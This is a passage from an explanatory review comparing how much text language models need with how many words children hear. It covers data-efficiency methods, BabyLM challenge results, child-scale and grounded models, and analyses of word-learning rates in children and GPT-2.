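The choice of formula matters too. Xu and colleagues fitted a law in which model size and text interact, much like the coupled law in the previous section:

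L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how abruptly a model goes from being short of parameters to being short of text. This law fit Kim and colleagues' own results with about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's error. Its loss floor is 0.31 nats when fitted to Xu and colleagues' runs, compared with about 1.9 in Kim and colleagues' fits. The losses come from separate experiments and aren't strictly comparable, but a sixfold difference in the floor means that fits to a few hundred million tokens provide little evidence about losses at trillions of tokens. The multiplier of five is well supported between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, which is the more useful range for a comparison with children.

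### Making new text from old

A developer can also have a model write new text to train on, instead of repeating the original. Kim and colleagues used this method to compress an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size, a technique called distillation. The ensemble generated text without a prompt, and the new model was trained on a mixture of that text and the original. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way, so it kept most of the ensemble's benefit. A student trained on the original text plus text from a single teacher of its own size also did better than the teacher. The generated text contains no outside information, so the gain must come from getting more out of the original tokens.

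Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, used the relations between documents to generate more training text. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how the words within a document depend on each other, but does little to teach it that two documents are about the same idea. In the remedy described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the developer first searches the corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a paper describing a type of neural network and the code that implements it. The developer then trains a model to write one document in each pair from the other, runs that model over the whole corpus, and adds its output to the training text.

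In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model and up to 1 trillion training tokens, this method consistently beat repetition. Yang and colleagues describe the gain as a significant fraction of what 20 times as much unique text would give. Because returns diminish, a given fraction of that gain corresponds to a much smaller fraction of the text. If the method achieved half the reduction in loss that 20 times the text would give, with β at 0.28, it would be equivalent to having about 3.3 times as much unique text.

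Paraphrasing is a similar method that takes less compute. Qin and colleagues had a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document in up to 16 versions, for example as a list of questions and answers. At the compute-optimal ratio of text to parameters, paraphrasing worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for models above about 190 million. Part of the saving in text is only apparent, because the paraphrasing model was itself pretrained, and a fair count would include the text it learned from.

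Some of the training can even use data with no language in it. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on 164 million tokens from simulated grids of 12 by 12 cells, each cell holding one of ten values. At every step, a small neural network with random weights set each cell's next value from its neighbours. Each sequence came from a different network, so the model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues saw this as practice in in-context learning. After ordinary pretraining on text, these models had 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity in the main comparisons than models trained on text alone, and they reached the same loss 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

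Later work has undercut this result. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4 per cent advantage, then changed the random initial values of the models' token representations. Both models improved, but the one trained only on text improved more, and the advantage disappeared. They also compared the methods at equal total computation, with models of up to 881 million parameters. Repeating a corpus of 100 million tokens gave a lower loss than using part of the computation on any of their synthetic sequences. Lee and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion parameters, so their result at that size has not yet been tested in the same way.

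Even with the better starting values, the synthetic stage still helped when it was added on top of a text budget of 50 or 100 million tokens. By 1 billion tokens the benefit was gone. The synthetic stage may thus give a model a useful prior when it has about as much language as a child, but ordinary text soon supplies the same prior.

### The savings beside the gap

The last column of this table divides the ratio of 115,000 from the worked example by each multiplier.

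| Method | Compared with | Worth how much more text | Ratio left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition at 130 million tokens, fitted ceiling (Qin and colleagues) | One pass | up to 28 times | 4,100 |
| Strong weight decay, infinite model (Kim and colleagues) | Tuned repetition | 2.29 times | 50,000 |
| The same with infinite ensembling (Kim and colleagues) | Tuned repetition | 5.17 times | 22,000 |
| Partly blanked text (Xu and colleagues) | Strong weight decay | 1.3 times | 88,000 |
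| New documents from related pairs (Yang and colleagues) | Repetition | less than 20 times | more than 5,750 |
| Cellular automata (Lee and colleagues) | Text only | 1.3 to 1.6 times, disputed | 72,000 to 88,000 |

Kim and colleagues also report a multiplier of 17.5, which doesn't belong in the table. They further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models beat one trained on 73 billion tokens with default settings. About half of the improvement over a default run on the same 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches and repeating the data, so the default settings used the data inefficiently. The model had also already been pretrained on a very large corpus.

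Some of the methods work together. The factor of 5.17 already includes repetition, strong weight decay, larger models and ensembling, and Xu and colleagues measured their factor of 1.3 with repetition and strong weight decay already in use. Nobody has tested blanked text in ensembles. Documents written from related pairs might combine well with strong regularisation, since one method changes the text and the other changes how the model learns from it.

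A generous upper estimate assumes that the gains from these methods multiply in full. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay in their repetition experiments, so the factor of 28 probably includes much of its benefit. Ensembling multiplies that by about 2.3 and blanked text by 1.3, for a total of about 80, which would reduce the ratio from 115,000 to about 1,400. Including the factor of 8.5 for an infinitely large model would still leave a ratio of more than 150, even though this counts some of the gain twice, because the ensemble figure already assumes infinitely large members. Known methods could plausibly remove about two of the five powers of ten.

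The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. Weight decay adds almost nothing to each step, and the automata added about half a per cent to the tokens in a typical run. Repetition multiplies the training compute by the number of epochs, and blanked text roughly doubles the compute for each step. Synthetic documents require training a second model and then generating the text.

Of these methods, ensembling takes the most computation. Training Kim and colleagues' five models of 1.4 billion parameters, each for about 16 epochs on 200 million tokens, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. A compute-optimal model trained on the same text in one pass would have 10 million parameters and take about 1/11,000 as much. At 15 trillion tokens, nobody could pay for an 11,000-fold increase in computation today, but if available computation grew fourfold a year, it would be possible in a little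 under seven years. With a child's quantity of text, computation is hardly an obstacle, since the whole ensemble needs less than a thousandth of what was used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

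## What does a model learn from as many words as a child hears?

The savings in the previous section are reductions in loss, and we can infer little from them about what a model can do after training on as many words as a child hears. Researchers have tested this since 2023 in the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The best entries pick the grammatical sentence from a pair almost as reliably as an adult does, but they do barely better than guessing on questions about the everyday world. Models of this size also fail on some of the constructions that interest linguists most.

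### The rules of BabyLM

The organisers of the first round, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, based the larger budget on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years that comes to between 24 and 84 million, which they rounded up to 100 million. The smaller budget corresponds to the first two to five years. (At Frank's upper bound of a million words a month, a child would pass 100 million soon after turning eight.)

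Entries limited to 100 million words compete in the Strict track, and those limited to 10 million compete in Strict-Small. The first round also had a Loose track, which allowed extra data without language, such as images or music. The 2024 round added a Multimodal track for text with pictures, and the 2025 round added an Interaction track, in which a larger model gives feedback to the one being trained.

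The first corpus contained 98 million words, but only 4.2 million came from CHILDES, the archive of children's conversations. Film subtitles made up 31 per cent and Wikipedia, including its simplified edition, another 25 per cent. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the child-oriented share at 39 per cent in this corpus and 70 per cent in the 2024 revision. The revised corpus uses essentially all the English in CHILDES, 29 million words, along with 26 million from children's stories and 15 million from the simplified Wikipedia. There is too little transcribed speech to children to fill the larger word limit. Since 2024, entrants have also been allowed to build their own corpus within the word limit.

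### Scoring a minimal pair

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 minimal pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Here is an invented pair of the same kind:

- The toys that fell off the table are broken.
- The toys that fell off the table is broken.

A model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each word after the words before it. The first seven words are the same in both sentences, so they cancel out of the comparison. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.08 and "is" 0.03, and then gives "broken" 0.010 after "are" and 0.006 after "is":

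"are broken": 0.08 × 0.010 = 0.00080

"is broken": 0.03 × 0.006 = 0.00018

The model gives the first sentence more than four times the probability of the second, so it gets this pair right. A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun, "table", would get it wrong. Guessing would score about 50 per cent over the whole test. A single adult agrees with the test's answers a little under 90 per cent of the time, but *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) notes that the combined judgement of several adults reaches 96 per cent, which may be the fairer standard.

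Other tests, such as GLUE, cover language understanding, including whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The small models score at or below chance on these tasks without extra training, so the organisers first fine-tune each one on examples of the task.

### The winners from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 round drew 31 teams and 162 models. The model ELC-BERT won both text tracks, scoring 85 per cent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words and 80 per cent after training on 10 million. The organisers' best baselines, ordinary models trained for comparison, scored 75 and 63 per cent. Contextualizer won the Loose track with 86 per cent on BLiMP. Its designers cut the corpus into chunks and recombined them in new contexts 40 times.

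ELC-BERT's designers, Charpentier and Samuel, won both text tracks again in 2024 with GPT-BERT. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) gives its BLiMP scores as 86.1 per cent with 100 million words and 81.2 per cent with 10 million, so ten times as many words raised the score by about five points. As Bazin and colleagues point out, only a third of its training text came from the BabyLM corpus. Another third was educational web pages, and the rest came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a large language model. The 100-million-word limit counts the Cosmopedia text but not the far larger amount of text used to train the model that wrote it.

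In 2024, models that made more passes over the corpus had scored higher, which favoured teams with more computers. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers therefore capped the words a model could see in training, counting repeats, at a billion in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, or ten passes over a full-sized corpus. They also gave separate prizes for language tasks and for human-likeness, which includes how well a model's word probabilities predict people's reading times.

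| Track and prize, 2025 | Winner | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, language tasks | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict, human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small, language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Strict-Small, human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction, language tasks | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Interaction, human-likeness | BLM | 20.8 | 20.4 |

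The best Strict baselines were versions of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained under the new cap, and neither Strict winner matched them. So with 100 million words, nobody in the 2025 competition improved on the previous year's method. MoEP's lead in human-likeness was much larger, and a good deal of it came from one test, which compares the order in which models and children learn words.

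For 2026, the BabyLM organisers added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese and merged the Multimodal and Interaction tracks into the two text tracks. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the new round's tests, which include commonsense questions that the organisers kept secret until shortly before the deadline. A separate contest for Chinese drew 18 teams. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that BERT-type models won all three tracks, though a GPT-2 model came third overall.

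### How GPT-BERT combines two kinds of prediction

GPT-type models learn by predicting the next word, while BERT-type models learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. In "The dog chased the cat up the tree", a GPT-type model has to predict "cat" from "The dog chased the", so "ball" would also be a sensible answer. A BERT-type model can also use "up the tree", which makes "cat" much more likely. However, a BERT-type model is trained to predict only the hidden words, perhaps 15 to 30 per cent of the text, while a GPT-type model is trained to predict every word. Filling in blanks is also an awkward way to produce new text.

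GPT-BERT learns both tasks with a single set of parameters. Combining them is difficult because the two kinds of model normally make their predictions at different positions. A GPT-type model predicts the fifth word, "cat", at the position of the fourth, "the", but a BERT-type model predicts it at the position of the blank. Charpentier and Samuel moved the BERT-type prediction back by one position, so the model predicts "cat" at "the" in both tasks. The same network can therefore do either task, depending only on whether the input has blanks and whether each position can draw on later words.

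The balance between filling in blanks and predicting the next word hardly affects GPT-BERT's scores. For the 2025 baselines, Charpentier and colleagues trained three versions of the model, with filling in blanks making up one-sixteenth, half or fifteen-sixteenths of the training. These versions scored 62.0, 62.7 and 63.0 respectively on the language tasks when they could use context on both sides. GPT-2, trained on the same corpus only to predict the next word, scored 55.4. That difference overstates the benefit of mixing the two tasks, because GPT-BERT also has a different internal design and more carefully chosen training settings.

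### Did a 100-million-word model beat Llama 2?

Warstadt and colleagues reported that ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, did better than Meta's Llama 2 (2023), which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. They also tested RoBERTa-base, an older BERT-type model trained on about 30 billion tokens.

| Model | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
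| ELC-BERT | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The claim is true of BLiMP, where ELC-BERT beat Llama by only one point. RoBERTa-base beat both models, and Bazin and colleagues found that BERT-type models generally do better on BLiMP than GPT-type models like Llama. ELC-BERT's lead may therefore come from the way it predicts words.

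ELC-BERT's lead of 0.03 in the overall score depends on MSGS, which tests whether a model follows grammatical or superficial rules. The model first learns to sort sentences for which a rule of each kind gives the same answer, such as whether the sentence contains an adjective and whether it contains the word "the". It is then tested on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one. MSGS counts for a fifth of the total, so ELC-BERT's advantage of 0.21 on it adds 0.042 to the overall score, which is more than its lead. Llama 2 was clearly ahead on GLUE, even though it had only examples in its prompt while ELC-BERT had been fine-tuned.

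ELC-BERT also went through its corpus more than 450 times, processing about 44 billion words in all. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words, which is 15,000 times as much distinct text as ELC-BERT had but only 35 times as many words as it processed. In 2025, with the cap of ten passes, some entries still scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so the result did not depend entirely on hundreds of repetitions.

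This allows a rough estimate of sample efficiency for one skill. A model needs at most 100 million distinct words to reach about 85 per cent on BLiMP, and a five-year-old has heard between 6 and 60 million words by Frank's bounds. If five-year-olds scored as well, the gap for this skill would be between about 2 and 17 times, compared with 115,000 times for total input. Nobody has given BLiMP to five-year-olds, but Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by that age.

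### What did not help

In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried curriculum learning, hoping that a model, like a child, would do better if it started with simple language. They put short sentences, common words or simple grammar first, or enlarged the vocabulary as training went on. Most attempts brought no consistent improvement, although one entry did well. The CLIMB entry compared many curricula against careful baselines, and none helped across the tests.

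Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2025, but the best entries again changed the architecture or the prediction task instead. Bazin and colleagues distinguish a training order that people choose in advance from one that follows the model's progress. The second kind does affect learning. AMLM-Hard-Decay, for example, hides the words that the model currently predicts worst. But this is a poor imitation of how parents talk, because they don't choose each word by calculating how badly the child would predict it.

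Feedback from a larger model has also had disappointing results so far. In the Interaction track, the student model continued a story and a Llama model rated the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. The winning entry scored 54.4 on language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of plain GPT-2 in the Strict track. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that such feedback is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining on text.

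### Is speech to children better training data?

Perhaps children need fewer words because the words they hear are better suited to learning. Adults speaking to small children use short sentences, repeat themselves and talk about what is in front of them. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested this by controlled rearing, which means keeping the model the same and changing its training data. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on 29 million words of CHILDES and compared them with models trained on Wikipedia, film subtitles, the BabyLM mixture and TinyDialogues, a set of synthetic conversations with children, generated by GPT-4.

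Feng, Goodman and Frank found that training on child-directed speech from CHILDES alone gave worse results than training on the BabyLM mixture. Ordering the conversations by the child's age made little difference, which fits the failures of curriculum learning, but disrupting the order of utterances within a conversation did affect the results. They concluded that children's advantage probably comes from how they learn rather than from the quality of their input.

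Other comparisons have had mixed results. Bazin and colleagues cite one in which GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score, and another in which training on a mostly spoken corpus, with a good share of speech to children, gave better results than training on Wikipedia. All of these experiments use transcripts. A transcript of "look at that one" leaves out the speaker's tone of voice, the pointing finger and the dog being pointed at, so the experiments cannot measure any benefit that depends on those.

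### Models of single households

BabyLM holds the text roughly constant and varies the method. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues did the reverse, using the head-camera transcripts from 20 families. They trained a separate model on each family's speech, four on mixtures of families, and one on all 2.8 million tokens. They repeated this for two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT. The results below are for the larger GPT-2.

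| Test | One family, average (142,000 tokens) | All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro (grammar, simple vocabulary) | 55.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| Word similarity (correlation with people's ratings) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| EWoK (everyday world knowledge) | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |

Training on twenty times as much speech thus raised the grammar score by 12 points and gave the model a weak ability to tell which words are similar, but did not measurably improve its world knowledge. GPT-BERT did no better than GPT-2 here, scoring 67.0 per cent on Zorro, so its advantage in the competition may appear only with more text. When the training text was the synthetic TinyDialogues, scores on all four tests rose as the amount increased from 10 to 200 million words. World knowledge can therefore improve with no more words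 than a child hears, at least when the text is written by GPT-4 and covers many varied situations.

Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed noticeably in quality. Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of the transcripts and checked which correlated with better scores. Models did better when neighbouring words were strongly associated, when sequences of nouns, verbs and other word classes were more varied, and when there were more exchanges in which the child's and caregiver's turns were related in meaning. This broadly agrees with research on which kinds of talk help children. But several of the strongest predictors, such as the number of words the child spoke, largely measure the length of the transcript. With 175 features and only 25 training sets, some of the other associations could well be due to chance.

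Feng and colleagues also compared the models with the children in the recordings. About every three months, parents marked on a checklist which words their child could say. The researchers used these reports to estimate the age at which half of children say each word, then tried to predict that age from how well a model predicted the word. Children tended to say words earlier if the models predicted them well, but none of these predictions was more accurate than one based on how often the word occurs.

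*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, October 2026) followed this up with a larger release of the recordings. Feng and Frank trained 144 models, nine for each of 16 children, on 100,000 words each. By Frank's bounds, a child hears that many words in three days to a month. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, which makes each word about 1.7 times as probable. The advantage was the same when the test speech came only from other people in the home, and about 0.46 bits remained 6 to 12 months later.

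Most of this advantage comes from vocabulary. Words absent from a model's training text made up 6 per cent of the test words but accounted for 95 per cent of it. They include names, household expressions and transcription errors. Feng and Frank also trained a 5-gram model, which counts word sequences and predicts each word from the four before it. In the example about the toys, those four words are "fell off the table", so it could not use "toys" to choose the verb. The 5-gram model's results for which homes resemble each other correlated at 0.91 with those of the neural models. Even after careful tuning, GPT-2 needed somewhere between 400,000 and 800,000 words to predict the recordings better than the 5-gram model, so it had no advantage at 100,000 words.

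Feng and Frank then kept the total at 100,000 words and drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Going from one child to 18 lowered the loss on a pooled test set by about 0.36 bits per word, mainly because the mixed training text was more like the test set. Grammar scores showed no clear trend. At 250,000 words, there was a hint of improvement on one way of scoring grammar but not on others. Drawing on more children may therefore help grammar a little when there is more text.

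They also compared real speech with the invented conversations in TinyDialogues, using equal numbers of words. Models trained on real speech usually did better on grammar, while those trained on TinyDialogues often did better on word similarity. Much of the grammar advantage came from one topic, the use of words such as "ever" and "any" that need a suitable context. A corpus that is better for one ability can evidently be worse for another, which may be why studies of child-directed speech disagree.

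### Models that also see

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on 61 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore at intervals between 6 and 25 months old. The footage covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking time and provided some 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

Their model has one network that turns a frame into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance occurred together, and less similar when they did not. If "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar lists, even though the training data has no labels showing which object the word refers to.

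To test it, Vong and colleagues gave the model a word and four frames from the child's recordings. Over 22 words, it chose the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. CLIP, a model of the same general type trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. The model trained on the child's recordings scored only 34.7 per cent over 64 words when the pictures showed unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds. So a model can learn the meanings of some common nouns from a small part of one child's experience, but those meanings remain closely tied to the things in that child's home, much as the text models are tied to one household's vocabulary. The experiment also does not show whether a model could learn words like "think" or "because" this way, since they cannot be pictured.

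Pictures have not yet helped in BabyLM. Half the words in its multimodal corpus come from captions to 2.9 million images, and the other half are ordinary text. No multimodal entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024. The only competition entry in 2025, BitMar, averaged 26.7 on the vision tests, against 49.7 for the best baseline. The baselines scored about 55 on language tasks, the same as text-only GPT-2.

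The way the competition was set up may explain some of this. Charpentier and colleagues agree with one workshop paper that the ready-made image representations they supplied may have held entrants back. That paper's model did beat the baselines, using a mechanism that adjusts, word by word, how much the model relies on the picture. Captions are also written for people looking at a photograph, and adults seldom describe a scene to a child that way.

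### Grammar comes before knowledge

A model trained on 10 million words can learn much of English grammar, which is the clearest success at child scale. Warstadt and colleagues regarded the BLiMP scores as evidence of real grammatical generalisation and expected human-level results within a few years. Three years after the first round, Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer still did not consistently reach human level on any test of syntax. The best BLiMP score in their review was still GPT-BERT's 86 per cent.

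Average scores hide some complete failures. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first in the sentence. Models trained on CHILDES tend to follow the simpler rule of moving whichever comes first. On PoSH-BENCH, a set of minimal pairs for such constructions, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent overall but barely beat guessing on forming questions. Raising the total to 50 million words did not help with questions. Whether such failures show that children have inborn knowledge of grammar is a separate question, but they do show that these models learn much of syntax rather than all of it.

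The models are much weaker on world knowledge. The best EWoK score in the 2024 round was 58.4 per cent, eight points above guessing, even with the help of educational web pages and Cosmopedia. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a secondary measure because its results appear noisy, so small differences between models mean little. The models are also weak at understanding what a speaker implies. Charpentier and colleagues describe an experiment on whether models notice irrelevant or uninformative answers. Performance improved with more training text, but models trained on 100 million words were still well behind children.

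The models also lack the flexibility that makes large language models useful. In 2025 the organisers again tried to replace fine-tuning with instructions and examples in the prompt, but in-context learning was again too weak to rely on. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 19 to 38 times the number of tokens in a 100-million-word corpus, and about two to four times what a model processes in ten passes over it.

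## Do children and models gain from experience in the same way?

BabyLM scores measure what a model knows after training. Two learners could know the same words after 20 million words of language but have learned them at very different rates. In his 2026 study of word learning, Frank concluded that children learn more from each new stretch of speech than from the one before, while language models gain at a constant proportional rate. If he is right, part of the data gap exists because children get better at learning as they go. The contrast he measured is large and holds up in most of his checks. It is less clear that children's learning speeds up, because a sharp threshold for saying a word would produce much the same curves.

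### Words as buckets

Frank started from an older idea in which each word has a bucket, and every time a child hears the word, a drop goes in. The child knows the word when its bucket is full. Buckets for common words fill quickly, and words with difficult meanings have bigger buckets.

In Frank's version, the probability that a child says a word depends on the child's ability θ minus the word's difficulty δ:

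P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent. (Psychologists score examinations with the same formula, the Rasch model, using questions in place of words.) Ability grows with the child's age t:

θ = ξ + κ × log(t/a₀) + log H

Here ξ is the child's learning efficiency, a₀ is a reference age of 18 months, and H is waking hours per month, which Frank set at 365. The exponent κ (kappa) controls how quickly ability grows.

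The effect of κ is easiest to see in the odds, the probability that the child says the word divided by the probability that the child doesn't. Substituting the second formula into the first gives odds proportional to t^κ. Suppose a child has a 1 per cent chance of saying a word, or odds of 1 to 99, and the child's experience then doubles.

- With κ = 1, the odds double to 2 to 99, a probability of 2 per cent.
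- With κ = 11, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048, to 2,048 to 99, a probability of about 95 per cent.

Frank calls a learner with κ = 1 a pure accumulator, because every drop is the same size. He takes a higher κ to mean that later drops are bigger.

The formula uses age, so applying it to experience assumes that children hear roughly the same amount of speech each month. Frank checked this in four collections of home recordings and found no significant change in words per hour between 8 and 36 months of age.

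### The estimates for children

The data come from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. Frank used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each with at least three checklists. The records form five datasets in three languages, and κ was between 10.6 and 13.3.

| Dataset | Children | κ, bucket model | κ, method used for language models | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
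| American English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| American English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| American English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 | – | – | 1.2 | – |

With κ fixed at 1, the formula fits badly. It predicts that children learn the checklist words between the ages of 5 months and 254 months (about 21 years), even though these are words that toddlers use. When κ is free to vary, the predicted range is 14 to 35 months.

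Frank ran a harder test, predicting checklists that were not used to fit the formula, for 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists each. Given five earlier checklists, a version with a shared κ above 1 predicted the next one better than the pure accumulator for 92 per cent of the children. Giving each child a separate κ did not improve the predictions further, so the figure of about 11 describes children in general and is a poor guide to any one child.

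The estimates also changed little when Frank used only the easier or harder half of the words, or different rules for excluding suspicious records.

### The same exponent in GPT-2

Frank trained GPT-2 networks with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words from CHILDES. He measured the surprisal (the model's loss) of 609 checklist words in passages held back from training. Each word's surprisal falls along an S-shaped curve during training, and the steepness of that curve against the logarithm of the amount of text gives a κ in the same units as the children's.

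He did this in two ways. In one, he followed individual models through 20 passes over the full corpus, a method that mixes new text with repeated text. In the other, he trained 180 separate models, ten at each of 18 corpus sizes from half a million to 24 million words, and compared them after training. In both cases κ was close to 1. Frank also found similar values in the published learning curves of four other networks from Chang and Bergen's *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), so the result is not limited to GPT-2 or to transcripts of children's conversations.

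Because the formulas for children and models differ, Frank also fitted the models' S-shaped curve to the children's data. For each word, he used the proportion of children who did not yet say it at each age. This gave median values of 6.3 to 10.2. Children start saying the same word at different ages, and averaging over them flattens the curve, so he simulated this effect and corrected for it. The corrected values are close to the original ones.

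### Constant proportional returns

A κ near 1 for single words accompanies a regular decline in the model's average loss. When model size is fixed, the scaling law reduces to L = E + B/D^β, where B/D^β is the avoidable loss. Doubling the amount of text, D, multiplies the avoidable loss by 2^(−β), whatever the starting amount. Frank's fit for the checklist words gives β ≈ 0.32, so each doubling removes about 20 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss.

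With his other constants, E ≈ 2.94 and B ≈ 312, going from half a million to a million words lowers the loss by about 0.9 nats, while going from 12 million to 24 million lowers it by about 0.3. The gain per word shrinks enormously, but the proportional gain stays the same. Frank expresses it as a derivative:

−(dL/d ln D) / (L − E) = β

He calls this ratio the proportional return. For children, he treated the average of −log P over the checklist words as a loss, which falls to zero when the child is certain to say every word. Their proportional return is then

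κ × (average of 1 − P) / (average of −log P)

If every word has the same probability for a child and κ = 11, the return is 2.4 when P is 1 per cent and 7.9 when P is 50 per cent, and it approaches 11 as P nears 100 per cent. So children's proportional returns rise while the models' stay flat, which is the contrast in Frank's title.

The rise itself is weak evidence, though. With κ = 1, the same formula gives 0.2, 0.7 and finally 1, so even a pure accumulator shows rising returns on this measure. Frank points out that 1 is the ceiling in this case. Children go far above it, and that result, which is the one that needs explaining, depends entirely on κ.

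### A sharp threshold would fit equally well

A high κ means that a word goes from unlikely to almost certain over a narrow range of experience. Bigger drops are one way to get this. Another is a sharp threshold between not saying a word and saying it. To see this, keep κ at 1 and multiply θ − δ by a sharpness factor λ:

odds = e^(λ(θ − δ))

The odds now grow as t^λ. Once ξ and δ are rescaled to match, λ = 11 fits the checklists exactly as well as κ = 11. Frank's pure accumulator has κ = 1 and a typical sharpness of 1, so its poor fit rules out a gradual transition but not drops of constant size. He also tested a version in which some words have sharper transitions than others, and κ stayed high. But the sharpness in that version varied around a typical value of about 1, and the dispute is about that typical value.

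If learning a word were like filling a bucket, the share of children who know the word would rise sharply with age, even if learning never sped up. Suppose the bucket takes 100 equal drops, which arrive at random at a steady average rate. At the age when the average child has received 78 drops, a given child has about a 1 per cent chance of having a full bucket. At twice that age, the bucket is almost certainly full.

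Better evidence for acceleration comes from how many times children hear a word before they say it. In Frank's illustration, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. He estimated exposures for each checklist word from its frequency in transcripts, and found that children needed far fewer exposures for the words they learned later. This doesn't depend on how sharp the threshold is. If every word required the same number of exposures and every exposure counted equally, a word ten times rarer would take ten times as long to learn, but children master the checklist between the ages of one and three, which is too narrow a range for such large differences.

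However, the checklist contains only words that many small children say, so it leaves out rare words that take many exposures to learn. This omission alone could create part of the trend. The trend is also clear only for nouns, where the age of learning accounts for 38 per cent of the variation in exposures. For verbs, descriptive words and function words (such as "the" and "of"), it accounts for between 3 and 13 per cent.

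The threshold matters even more in the comparison with language models. Surprisal is a graded measure that falls a little with each batch of text, whereas a parent's mark on a checklist is a yes or a no. Suppose we counted a word as known once a model's surprisal had fallen halfway from its starting value to its lowest, and the amount of text needed to get there varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 16 per cent. The share of runs that had reached this threshold would then rise with a κ of about 11, even though the surprisal curve in every run had a κ of 1. Fitting the same S-shaped curve to models and children doesn't remove this difference, because the curve still describes surprisal for the models and the proportion who know the word for the children. Scoring Frank's 180 models with a yes-or-no cut-off would be an easy way to find out how much of the contrast remains.

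### Parents' reports and maturing brains

Parents' reports are a well-tested measure of which words a child says, but a child who has just become able to pronounce more sounds may start saying many words that have been familiar for months. That would steepen the curve without any change in how fast the child learns what words mean. Frank acknowledges that the checklists partly reflect general speaking ability and calls a link to direct tests of vocabulary an important next step.

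Age also brings more than experience. Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined data from many studies and found that children's recognition of spoken words improves continuously from infancy to the age of five, in close step with early vocabulary. A child who recognises familiar words faster can get more out of the rest of the sentence. GPT-2 has the same number of parameters and the same internal design on its last day of training as on its first. So κ for children combines the effects of hearing more language with the effects of growing older, and κ for models contains only the first. (Learning to learn, in which early words help with later ones, is another possible cause of acceleration.)

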